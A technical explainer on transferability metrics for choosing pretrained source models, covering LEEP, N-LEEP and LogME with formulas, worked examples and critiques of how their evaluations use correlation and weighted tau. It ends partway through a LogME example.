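# Transferability metrics: ranking source models with LEEP and LogME, and why a ranking does not forecast performance at other data sizes

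## What problem do transferability metrics solve?

Transferability metrics are formulas that estimate how useful a trained machine-learning model will be as the starting point for a new task. A metric gives each candidate model a single score without training the model any further. Someone with a new task and a long list of candidates can then train only the few that score highest. Most research on these metrics is in computer vision. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, trace the field to two metrics published in 2019. LEEP and LogME followed in 2020 and 2021, and researchers still compare new metrics against them.

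### Borrowing a trained network

A deep neural network trained from scratch usually needs far more labelled examples than a hospital or a small company can collect. Transfer learning reduces this need. Someone first trains a network on a large general dataset, such as the photographs of ImageNet or a large collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Others then adapt this source model to a narrower target task, such as spotting tumours in scans. The labelled examples they have for that task make up the target dataset. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, describe "negative transfer", in which a source too unlike the target makes the results worse.

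A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers (a feature vector), and the head turns that vector into a probability for each label. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) treats the final layer as the head and everything before it as the extractor. An ImageNet head produces probabilities only for ImageNet's categories, so anyone adapting the network to new labels, such as a radiologist's diagnoses, has to fit a new head.

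There are two standard ways to continue from there. Head retraining keeps the extractor's weights fixed and trains only the new final layer, using the vectors the extractor produces for the target inputs, called its frozen features. Fine-tuning also attaches a new head, but it continues training all the weights on the target dataset, so the features shift towards the new task. Fine-tuning takes much more computation.

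Most transferability metrics compute their score from the source model before any adaptation, but users usually care about performance after fine-tuning, when the features have changed. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges this limitation in its own metric and leaves the change in features to future work.

### Why not just try them all?

Transferability metrics are needed because no single source model is best for every task. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 models on each of 14 three-dimensional medical imaging tasks, and none reached the top three on all of them. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine segmentation tasks, which involve marking the exact region that a lesion or organ occupies. One model ranked first at outlining multiple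 sclerosis lesions and 21st at outlining the arteries of the brain.

Pretraining did not always help. Two of the 23 candidates were controls with random starting weights, and one of them came second at estimating a patient's age from a brain scan, ahead of all seven networks of the same architecture pretrained on the benchmark's full main image collection.

Finding this out meant fine-tuning every candidate, which took 1,820 hours of computing jobs for the seven segmentation tasks with complete time logs, or about 11 hours per model and task. A fair comparison takes even longer, because a good model can perform badly with the wrong fine-tuning settings, chiefly the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero). You et al. searched a grid of seven learning rates and seven weight decays, 49 combinations, for each model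 on each dataset. In one of their timings, that search took nearly two days, while computing a LogME score took 50 seconds.

Most transferability metrics need at least one forward pass per candidate, meaning one run of the source model over the target inputs. *ModelLens* (2026) points out that with tens of thousands of public models to choose from, even one pass for each takes too much compute. These metrics therefore suit a preselected pool of ten or a few hundred candidates.

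### The ranking task

You and colleagues state the task as follows. There are $M$ source models, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, and one target dataset of $n$ labelled examples, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$. Let $T_m$ be the performance that model $\phi_m$ reaches on the target task after fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. A transferability metric has to produce a score $S_m$ for each model from $\phi_m$ and $\mathcal{D}$, ideally with no fine-tuning. A perfect metric would satisfy, for every pair of models,

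$$S_i > S_j \iff T_i > T_j .$$

*Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation of Medical Foundation Models for Segmentation* (2026) states the same condition as the ideal for its own score. The reference ranking orders the models by $T_m$, and a metric succeeds to the extent that its scores reproduce that ranking.

The condition depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all, or applying any other increasing function, does not affect whether they meet it. The task does not require the source models' pretraining data, which is often unavailable. The candidates can differ in architecture, or share one architecture and differ only in their pretraining dataset, in which case the same procedure ranks datasets.

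Testing a transferability metric requires fine-tuning every candidate model, which is the work the metric is meant to avoid. In the procedure described in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022), researchers compute the metric's scores, fine-tune every candidate, measure each model's accuracy on held-out test examples, and check how well the scores agree with the accuracies. The metric saves computation later, when someone relies on it for a new task.

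### Measuring agreement

The oldest measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (S_m - \bar S)(T_m - \bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (S_m - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (T_m - \bar T)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Nguyen and colleagues used it to evaluate LEEP. Its weakness here is that a metric can order the models perfectly without lying on a line. Suppose four models reach accuracies of 80, 85, 88 and 90%, and a metric gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The order is flawless, and the Pearson correlation is only 0.66.

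Kendall's tau looks at order alone. Take every pair of models and ask whether the score and the fine-tuned performance agree on which is better. An agreeing pair is concordant and a disagreeing pair is discordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(T_i - T_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(S_i - S_j),$$

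where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Here are four invented models with one mistake in the scores:

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −0.5 |
| B | 88% | −0.8 |
| C | 85% | −0.7 |
| D | 80% | −1.2 |

Four models make six pairs. The scores order every pair correctly except B–C, where C has the higher score but B has the higher accuracy. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

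You et al. note that, without ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that the metric correctly orders a pair of models drawn at random from the pool. In the example, this is 0.83, or five pairs out of six. A τ of 0 corresponds to a coin flip, and a τ of 0.5 to a 75% chance of ordering the pair correctly. If τ is negative, a user would do better to reverse the ranking.

Plain tau penalizes swapping the two worst models as much as swapping the two best, though hardly anyone choosing a model cares about the worst two. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, found the same problem in rankings of Wikipedia pages. Different measures of a page's importance produced nearly identical top-20 lists, but tau between them was low because millions of obscure pages were in roughly random order. Vigna's weighted tau gives the item at rank $r$, counting from zero, a weight of $1/(r+1)$,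 and gives each pair the sum of its two items' weights. The statistic is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs.

In the example, A to D get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the six pair weights add up to 6.25. The wrongly ordered pair, B–C, weighs 0.83, so the weighted tau is (5.42 − 0.83)/6.25, or 0.73. The weighted tau would have been 0.52 if the metric had swapped A and B instead, and 0.81 if it had swapped C and D. Plain tau is 0.67 in all three cases.

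Two details matter when comparing published figures. First, the ranks can come from the scores or from the fine-tuned performance. The widely used implementation in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, computes the index both ways by default and averages the two, although both ways give the same answer for a single swap of neighbours, as here. Second, the divisor has to be the total weight. The formula printed by Singh and colleagues divides by the number of pairs, so a perfect ranking of four models would score 1.04 instead of 1.

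Most recent papers report weighted tau, and some still interpret it as the chance of ordering a pair correctly. Kaichao You and colleagues, for example, convert a weighted tau of about 0.5 into a probability of at least 75%. With weighted tau, however, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of the total weight on correctly ordered pairs. That share is 0.76 for the A–B swap and 0.91 for the C–D swap, although the metric ordered five of the six pairs correctly in both cases. Percentages derived from weighted tau are therefore best treated as rough.

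### Order, gap and curve

All of these measures concern which of two source models is better. This report calls that the order question. Users often have two other questions in mind, and it is easy to confuse the three.

The gap question is how much better one model is than another, which tau does not measure. If Model D in the table had reached 40% instead of 80%, tau would still be 0.67. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy lost by a choice with simple regret, the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the chosen one. The paper studies a related problem, choosing among models that link images and text when only a written description of the task is available. On a traffic-sign dataset, one selection method did better than another on both standard ranking measures, but only the other method picked the best model.

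Regret measures the accuracy gap between models once their true accuracies are known. Estimating that gap from the scores in advance is harder. You et al. scored four image models on an aircraft recognition task and ranked them correctly, but the scores ranged only from 0.934 to 0.950, while the accuracies ranged from 81.7% to 88.1%. A reader could not infer the accuracy range of more than six percentage points from the score range of 0.016. The same score difference can also correspond to different accuracy gaps. Singh et al. found that on a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 2.5 or 0.5 percentage points. The size of the gap matters if the higher-scoring model also needs more compute to run.

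The curve question asks how performance will move when something changes: more target data, more pretraining, a larger model. A hospital with 500 labelled scans might want to know whether another 2,000 would be worth the radiologists' time. The basic tool here is the learning curve, which gives a model's test performance as a function of the number of training examples. A common approximation is

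$$\text{error}(n) = a + b\,n^{-c},$$

with $n$ the number of examples. The constant $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, $b$ sets how much avoidable error there is to begin with, and $c$ sets how fast it shrinks. Take $a = 0.05$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. The error is 15% at 100 examples, 10% at 400 and 6% at 10,000. The first 300 extra examples buy five points and the next 9,600 buy four. An estimate of performance at a size nobody has tried yet is a forecast, and it depends on all three constants. Formulas that also take in pretraining and model size go by the name of scaling laws for transfer.

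### One target or one source model?

A metric can rank many source models for one target task, which is the problem described so far, or many target tasks for one source model, to find out which tasks that model will handle best. The same formula is used for both, and papers have reported both as transferability. This ambiguity makes some published results look stronger than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested LEEP on many target tasks with a single source model. They built 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from the image dataset CIFAR-100, and found Pearson correlations above 0.94 between LEEP scores and accuracy. They also ran a much smaller test that compared nine source models on one target.

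Agostinelli and colleagues tested a metric that used only the number of classes, since a task with two classes is easier than a task with 100. Over pools of tasks built in the same way from four datasets, it reached an average weighted tau of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for LEEP and 0.90 for the best metric. When every task in a pool had the same number of classes, LEEP fell to 0.42 and the best metric to 0.54, while LogME rose from −0.78 to 0.46. Much of the apparent accuracy of LEEP and the best metric had come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. That doesn't help someone choosing among source models for a single target task, because the number of classes is the same for every candidate.

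## How does LEEP score a source model?

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) measures how useful a source model's original labels are for predicting the labels in a new dataset. Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet is applied to satellite photographs of fields and harbours. ImageNet has no label for a satellite view of either, but the classifier might label most of the fields "maze" and most of the harbours "dock". Translating "maze" into field and "dock" into harbour would then classify most of the photographs correctly without any training. LEEP builds such a translation table from the target dataset and scores the source model by how well the table predicts the target labels.

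### The three steps

The source model $\theta$ was trained on a set of labels $\mathcal{Z}$. The target dataset has $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with each label $y_i$ in the set $\mathcal{Y}$.

LEEP first runs every target input through the source model, including its old head, and records the output probabilities. The probability of old label $z$ on input $x_i$ is written $\theta(x_i)_z$. Nguyen and colleagues call these dummy distributions, because the old labels may mean nothing for the target inputs.

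The second step builds the table. For each pair of a target label $y$ and an old label $z$, it adds up the probability of $z$ over the examples whose true label is $y$:

$$\hat P(y,z) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\frac{\theta(x_i)_z}{n} .$$

Dividing by the total for $z$ gives the estimated probability of each target label given each old label:

$$\hat P(y\mid z) = \frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}, \qquad \hat P(z)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\hat P(y,z).$$

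LEEP splits each photograph's count across the source classes according to the probabilities the source model assigns. A photograph with 70% on "dock" and 30% on "maze" adds 0.7 to the "dock" column of the table and 0.3 to the "maze" column.

The third step uses the table as a classifier, which the paper names the expected empirical predictor (EEP). For an input $x$, it averages the table's columns, weighting each by the probability of that old label. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probability that the EEP gives to the correct target label:

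$$\text{LEEP}(\theta,\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big).$$

The logarithm is natural. A score of 0 would mean that the EEP gave the correct label a probability of 1 on every example, and the score falls further below 0 as the predictions get worse.

Nearly all the computation is in the first step, a single forward pass. The table grows with the number of the source model's labels, so *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lists the added computation as a drawback for heads with thousands of outputs. In the paper's own measurements, though, this was only about 0.1% of the computation in the forward pass.

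### A worked example

Take a source model with two old labels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a target dataset of four images, two labelled *a* and two labelled *b*. The source model returns these probabilities:

| Image | Probability of $z_1$ | Probability of $z_2$ | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | a |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | a |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | b |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | b |

That is the first step. For the second, add up each column separately for the *a* images and the *b* images, and divide by 4:

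- $\hat P(a,z_1) = (0.9+0.8)/4 = 0.425$ and $\hat P(a,z_2) = (0.1+0.2)/4 = 0.075$
- $\hat P(b,z_1) = (0.3+0.2)/4 = 0.125$ and $\hat P(b,z_2) = (0.7+0.8)/4 = 0.375$

The column totals are $\hat P(z_1)=0.55$ and $\hat P(z_2)=0.45$. Dividing each column's entries by its total gives $\hat P(a\mid z_1)=0.773$, $\hat P(b\mid z_1)=0.227$, $\hat P(a\mid z_2)=0.167$ and $\hat P(b\mid z_2)=0.833$. The old label $z_1$ mostly corresponds to *a*, and $z_2$ to *b*.

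For the third step, compute the probability that the EEP gives to each image's correct label:

| Image | Probability of the correct label | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.773 + 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.712 | −0.340 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.773 + 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.652 | −0.428 |
| 3 | 0.3 × 0.227 + 0.7 × 0.833 = 0.652 | −0.428 |
| 4 | 0.2 × 0.227 + 0.8 × 0.833 = 0.712 | −0.340 |

The average of the last column is −0.384, which is the LEEP score.

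A second source model returns the same four pairs of probabilities but swaps the middle two, giving (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) for the *a* images and (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) for the *b* images. Its old labels barely separate *a* from *b*, and its LEEP score is −0.685. A third model that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every image would score −0.693, the logarithm of one half. LEEP therefore ranks the first model well ahead of the second, and the second just ahead of the third.

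### The upper bound

LEEP can never exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new head trained on the same frozen features. The proof takes one line. Let $w$ be the feature extractor, $\mathcal{K}$ the set of heads under consideration, $l(w,k)$ the average log-likelihood of head $k$ on the target dataset, and $k^*$ the head in $\mathcal{K}$ that maximizes it. The EEP is itself a head, since it computes its prediction from the features by way of the old head. If $\mathcal{K}$ contains the EEP, the maximum over $\mathcal{K}$ is at least the EEP's own log-likelihood, which is LEEP by definition. Hence

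$$\text{LEEP}(\theta,\mathcal{D}) \le l(w,k^*).$$

A new head is normally a linear layer followed by a softmax (the function that turns raw scores into probabilities). The EEP does not have that form, so Nguyen and colleagues add it to $\mathcal{K}$ separately to meet the condition that $\mathcal{K}$ contains it. In principle, one would then train the linear head, compare it with the EEP and keep the better of the two. In their experiments, they skip the comparison and use the linear head.

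LEEP can be far below the log-likelihood that a retrained head reaches. In the example, the first model gives $z_1$ more than half the probability on exactly the *a* images. A new linear head can therefore separate the two classes perfectly and bring its log-likelihood arbitrarily close to 0, while LEEP stays at −0.384. The bound also applies only when the head alone is retrained, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes $w$.

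Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PACTran*, raise two further objections. The first is that LEEP's table does not give the highest possible average log-likelihood. In the example, a table that always translates $z_1$ to *a* and $z_2$ to *b* has an average of −0.227, well above LEEP's −0.384. The more serious objection is that LEEP fits the table and scores it on the same examples, so the score behaves like a training error. Suppose a source model with 1,000 old labels gives each of 250 target images a different label with full confidence. Each old label in use would then point to a single image, and every relevant entry in the table would be 1. LEEP would reach its maximum of 0, even though the table would be useless for a 251st image.

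In *Generalization Bounds for Deep Transfer Learning Using Majority Predictor Accuracy*, which shares two authors with the LEEP paper, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2022) translate each old label into its most common target label and measure the accuracy of that translation. They prove that, with high probability, the retrained model's error rate on new examples is at most the sum of the source model's training error, the translation's error rate, and a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the size of the network's weights. The result again applies to a new head on frozen features.

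### The lower bound and negative conditional entropy

LEEP grew out of an earlier metric, negative conditional entropy (NCE), from Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*. They considered one set of inputs with two sets of labels, such as face photographs labelled both with the person's identity and with facial attributes. Conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ measures how uncertain the target label remains once the source label is known, and NCE is its negative:

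$$\text{NCE}(Y\mid Z) = \sum_{y,z}\hat P(y,z)\log\hat P(y\mid z).$$

Here $\hat P$ comes from counting whole labels, without any model. NCE is 0 if each source label always occurs with the same target label, and −log 2 if every source label splits evenly between two target labels. Tran and colleagues proved that the best retrained head has an average log-likelihood of at least NCE plus the source model's own average log-likelihood on the source labels. This bound is lower when the source task is hard or the source and target labels are loosely related.

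To compute NCE when only a source model is available, Nguyen and colleagues give each target input a dummy label $z_i$, the old label with the highest probability. They then state a lower bound for LEEP:

$$\text{LEEP}(\theta,\mathcal{D}) \ge \text{NCE}(Y\mid Z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\theta(x_i)_{z_i}.$$

The worked example contradicts this inequality. Its dummy labels are $z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2$, which match *a, a, b, b* perfectly, so NCE is 0. The second term is the average logarithm of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, or −0.227. The right-hand side is therefore −0.227, which is larger than LEEP's −0.384. The proof goes wrong when it applies an identity to LEEP's soft-count table that holds only for NCE's hard counts. Using soft counts throughout lowers the right-hand side to −0.447, and the inequality holds. With hard counts throughout, the right-hand side is a valid lower bound for the best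 retrained head, as in the 2019 theorem, but not for LEEP.

A sound lower bound is available by a different route. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logs. Applying this to each term of LEEP gives

$$-H(Y) \;\le\; -H_{\text{soft}}(Y\mid Z) \;\le\; \text{LEEP}(\theta,\mathcal{D}),$$

where $H_{\text{soft}}$ is the conditional entropy computed from LEEP's own table and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target labels by themselves. The first inequality holds because knowing $Z$ can't make $Y$ more uncertain on average. In the example the three quantities are −0.693, −0.498 and −0.384. None of this changes how anyone computes LEEP, but the left-hand end matters for reading the experiments, because it depends on the target labels alone.

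NCE also ignores how confident the source model is. A model that gave its top label 51% probability on every input would get the same NCE as one that gave the same labels 99%, but LEEP would score the two models differently.

### What the experiments found

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues ranked target tasks for a fixed source model. They used two source models, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet and a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They adapted each model to their 200 random tasks by head retraining and by fine-tuning, and computed the Pearson correlation between LEEP and test accuracy. The first two rows of the table below give the results.

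| Target tasks | Source data | Head retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–100 classes of CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.967 |
| 2–100 classes of CIFAR-100, all images | ImageNet | 0.974 | 0.944 |
| 5 classes of CIFAR-100, 50 images each | CIFAR-10 | 0.744 | 0.396 |
| 5 classes of CIFAR-100, 50 images each | ImageNet | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| 4 classes of FashionMNIST, 30 images each | CIFAR-10 | 0.518 | 0.339 |
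| 4 classes of FashionMNIST, 30 images each | ImageNet | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| 5 classes of CIFAR-100, 50 images each, 15% of labels wrong | ImageNet | 0.612 | 0.348 |

The lower rows use small target datasets, where people need transfer learning most. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing. Most correlations there are above 0.5. The exceptions are all for fine-tuning: 0.396 and 0.339 from the CIFAR-10 model, and 0.348 from the ImageNet model when some labels are wrong. A correlation of 0.396 accounts for about 16% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to rely on for a single task.

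Head retraining gives the higher correlation in every row, as expected, because LEEP has a theoretical link to frozen features but not to fine-tuned ones.

NCE and LEEP never differed by more than 0.001 on the large tasks, but LEEP did better on some of the small ones. When fine-tuning from ImageNet to five classes of CIFAR-100, for example, LEEP reached 0.762 and NCE 0.584. This is likely because, with only 250 images, most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels have a hard count of zero or one, and a label that occurs once appears to predict its image's class perfectly. LEEP's soft counts reduce this problem by spreading each image over many labels.

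Another set of tasks had two classes, one five times as large as the other. The paper measured success on these tasks with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.86. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, point out that these tasks did not cover other imbalances or larger numbers of classes. In their medical benchmark, LEEP gave the steadiest rankings on small samples, but those rankings agreed poorly with fine-tuned performance.

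LEEP scores are also related to training speed. For each small task, Nguyen and colleagues trained a reference model from scratch on the target dataset. They then fine-tuned the source model and compared its accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the training data) with the reference model's final accuracy. They split the CIFAR-100 tasks into five levels by LEEP score and averaged the curves within each level. The average curves for higher-scoring levels caught up with the reference model in fewer epochs and finished further above it. However, these averages hide the spread between tasks. Five group averages can be cleanly ordered even when correlations are as low as those in the table, so this result supports LEEP as a guide to groups of tasks more than to individual tasks.

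The paper tests the choice among source models only once, with nine ImageNet classifiers as candidates and the full CIFAR-100 dataset as the target. The classifiers range from a quarter-width MobileNet, built for phones, to the very large SENet154. For head retraining, LEEP predicted the accuracies well and did better than the three other measures. NCE predicted poorly for one of the MobileNets, and both the H-score (a metric based on the features) and ImageNet accuracy predicted poorly for SENet154.

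None of the four measures predicted fine-tuned accuracy well, and they did worst on the two smallest ResNets. The paper suggests that fine-tuned performance depends on a network's architecture and size, which these measures do not take into account. With only nine models and one target dataset, neither result is strong evidence, but the fine-tuning result is the one that matters to most users.

### Why class counts flatter LEEP and NCE

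The correlations above 0.94 are due in large part to the varying number of classes, as Agostinelli and colleagues showed using only the class count. LEEP and accuracy both have floors that fall as the number of classes grows. LEEP's floor is $-H(Y)$, which for $C$ equally common classes is $-\log C$, or −0.69 for two classes and −4.61 for 100. Accuracy's floor is set by guessing, which is right half the time with two classes and 1% of the time with 100.

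A source model that returns identical outputs for every image is useless for any task. On a task with $C$ equally sized classes, its LEEP score would be exactly $-\log C$, and a new head on its features could do no better than guess, with accuracy $1/C$. Both numbers fall as $C$ rises, so their rank correlation across such tasks would be 1 even though the model is useless. NCE has the same floor of $-\log C$ and the same problem. Class imbalance also changes the floor, which is −0.45 for two classes in a ratio of one to five and −0.69 for two equal classes.

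When the tasks differ in this way, the correction is to correlate the scores with relative accuracy, which compares a result with a baseline for that task. If the baseline is guessing, 50% accuracy is equal to chance with two classes but 50 times chance with 100. The worthless model then gets the same relative accuracy on every task, and the spurious agreement disappears. A matching adjustment to the score is to add $H(Y)$ to LEEP, which makes its lower bound 0 for every task and changes the score in the worked example from −0.384 to 0.309.

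Agostinelli and colleagues recommend giving every task the same number of classes instead. On CIFAR-100, the dataset behind LEEP's headline figures, that change cut LEEP's weighted tau from 0.909 to 0.304. The drop was smaller on a dataset of dog breeds, where weighted tau was still 0.703 with the class count fixed. LEEP therefore carries information about transfer, but considerably less than the original correlations suggest.

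### N-LEEP: replacing the old head

LEEP needs a source model with a classification head. Many newer models have none because their developers pretrained them without labels, for instance by training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated. Li and colleagues add that a head trained on the source data is often overconfident on the target inputs, so its probabilities are a poor basis for the table.

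Their alternative, N-LEEP, discards the old head and makes new "labels" out of the target data. It collects the frozen features of the target examples and compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the compressed features as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For an input $x$ with compressed features $s$, the probability of belonging to cluster $v$ is

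$$P(v\mid x) \propto \pi_v\,\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v),$$

where $\pi_v$ is the cluster's overall share, $\mu_v$ its centre and $\Sigma_v$ its spread. These probabilities take the place of $\theta(x)_z$, and the second and third steps of LEEP go ahead as before. The default settings keep 80% of the variance and use five clusters for every target class. The rankings changed little when the authors varied both settings.

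One study compared LEEP and N-LEEP on four image classification tasks, using several groups of source models. In a group of twelve 50-layer ResNets, saved at different stages of pretraining on three datasets, N-LEEP had an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 and LEEP 0.55. In a group of 13 different architectures, N-LEEP had 0.51 and LEEP 0.45. In a third group of 16 models, which mixed supervised, self-supervised and generative pretraining, N-LEEP had 0.76, while LEEP could not score all the models.

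LEEP and N-LEEP each ranked the best of the 13 architectures first on only one of the four tasks. LEEP ranked it in the top three on three tasks, and N-LEEP on one. But the models N-LEEP ranked first averaged 99.7% of the best available accuracy, compared with 97.4% for LEEP. In a later and much larger comparison, Agostinelli and colleagues found that N-LEEP was the best metric for choosing among source architectures.

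"Ranking Neural Checkpoints", which introduced N-LEEP, conjectures that it outperforms LEEP because its cluster probabilities are better calibrated than the old head's, meaning that they match real frequencies more closely. N-LEEP keeps LEEP's other weaknesses. As Ding and colleagues note, its table still does not maximize the likelihood, and N-LEEP still fits and scores the table on the same examples.

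N-LEEP also needs enough images to fit its clusters. With five clusters per class, the 102-class flower dataset in the original benchmark requires 510 clusters from 2,040 training images, an average of four images per cluster. On some of the smaller medical datasets that Claßen and colleagues tested, the fit failed and N-LEEP returned no score. Using fewer clusters and keeping more of the variance reduced the problem.

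## How does LogME score a source model?

LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) measures how well a linear model can explain the target labels from a source model's frozen features. It doesn't use the old head, which LEEP depends on, so it can score models pretrained without labels. It also works when the target is a number, such as an object's position, instead of a category. Another objection to LEEP is that it fits a predictor and then scores it on the same examples. LogME addresses this by averaging over all linear models instead of picking the one that fits best.

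### The linear model

Run the $n$ target inputs through the feature extractor. Each input $x_i$ gives a vector $f_i$ of $D$ numbers, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $F$. Suppose for now that each label $y_i$ is a single number. You and colleagues model it as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, because the usual way to adapt a network is to attach one new linear layer:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^{-1}I), \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(w^\top f_i,\ \beta^{-1}).$$

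The vector $w$ holds one weight per feature. The first expression is the prior, which describes what weights to expect before seeing any labels. A large $\alpha$ means the weights are probably close to zero. The second expression describes the noise, and a large $\beta$ means the labels should be close to the predictions.

### Evidence instead of the best fit

Scoring a source model by the likelihood of the labels under the best weights would reward overfitting. Adding a feature can never lower this likelihood, since the new feature's weight can always be set to zero. Once there are as many independent features as examples, the linear model can reproduce any labels, including random ones. Image networks commonly produce a thousand or more features, and a hospital may have only a few hundred labelled scans. Every candidate would then fit perfectly, and the ranking would be meaningless.

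LogME uses the evidence instead, also known as the marginal likelihood:

$$p(y\mid F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw .$$

The evidence is the likelihood averaged over all weight vectors, each counted in proportion to its prior probability. A single vector that fits perfectly adds little to the average if nearly all the others fit badly.

Evidence penalizes flexibility because probabilities have to add up to 1. Before it is fitted to the labels, the linear model spreads its probability over every set of labels it could produce. If the features are flexible enough to fit anything, each set gets little probability, including the real one. Features score well when they make labels like the real ones probable before fitting.

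Statisticians use evidence to choose among models in general. LogME computes the version that Soch (2020) defines in *Empirical Bayesian log model evidence*, which sets quantities such as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the values that maximize the evidence. This step fits two numbers to the labels, so some overfitting is still possible, but far less than when fitting a thousand weights.

You et al. also compared LogME with retraining a head. On Caltech, a dataset of everyday objects, they trained new heads on the frozen features of ten models. LogME agreed better with the models' fine-tuned accuracies than the heads' accuracies did, even after an extensive search over the strength of the heads' regularization. A longer search sometimes made the heads' agreement worse, which You et al. attributed to overfitting. Computing LogME took about a third of the time needed to train one head. These results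 come from a single dataset, so they give only modest support for using evidence over head retraining.

### The formula

Both parts of the model are Gaussian, so the integral has an exact solution. Its logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac n2\log\beta + \frac D2\log\alpha - \frac n2\log 2\pi - \frac\beta2\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2 - \frac\alpha2 m^\top m - \frac12\log|A|,$$

$$A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F, \qquad m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y .$$

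Here $m$ is the average weight vector once the labels are known, and $|A|$ is the determinant of $A$. The formula is easier to read with its terms regrouped:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac n2\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi}}_{\text{noise level}} - \underbrace{\frac\beta2\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2}_{\text{misfit}} - \underbrace{\frac\alpha2 m^\top m}_{\text{size of weights}} - \underbrace{\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log\Big(1+\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha}\Big)}_{\text{flexibility}} .$$

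Each $\sigma_i$ is an eigenvalue of $F^\top F$ and measures how strongly the features vary along one of $D$ directions. An ordinary log-likelihood has only the first two terms. The last term penalizes every direction the model could use, whether or not that direction helps predict the labels.

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximize $\mathcal{L}$ depend on $m$, and $m$ depends on them. LogME therefore starts with both at 1 and alternates between computing $m$ and updating the two numbers:

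$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha+\beta\sigma_i}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{m^\top m}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{n-\gamma}{\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2}.$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. Each direction adds a value between 0, when the prior determines the weight, and 1, when the labels do. The update for $\alpha$ matches the prior to the typical size of the weights. The update for $\beta$ matches the noise to the typical error, with $n$ reduced by $\gamma$ because the weights were fitted to the same data. Kaichao You and colleagues report that the updates settle within three rounds in practice.

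The log evidence grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the last step divides by $n$:

$$\text{LogME} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\alpha^*,\beta^*)}{n},$$

where the stars mark the maximizing values. The division doesn't affect the ranking for one target dataset, because $n$ is the same for every source model.

### A worked example

Suppose four examples have labels (1, 0, 0, −1) and a single feature with values (1, 1, −1, −1). Then $F^\top F = 4$, which is also its only eigenvalue, and $F^\top y = 2$.

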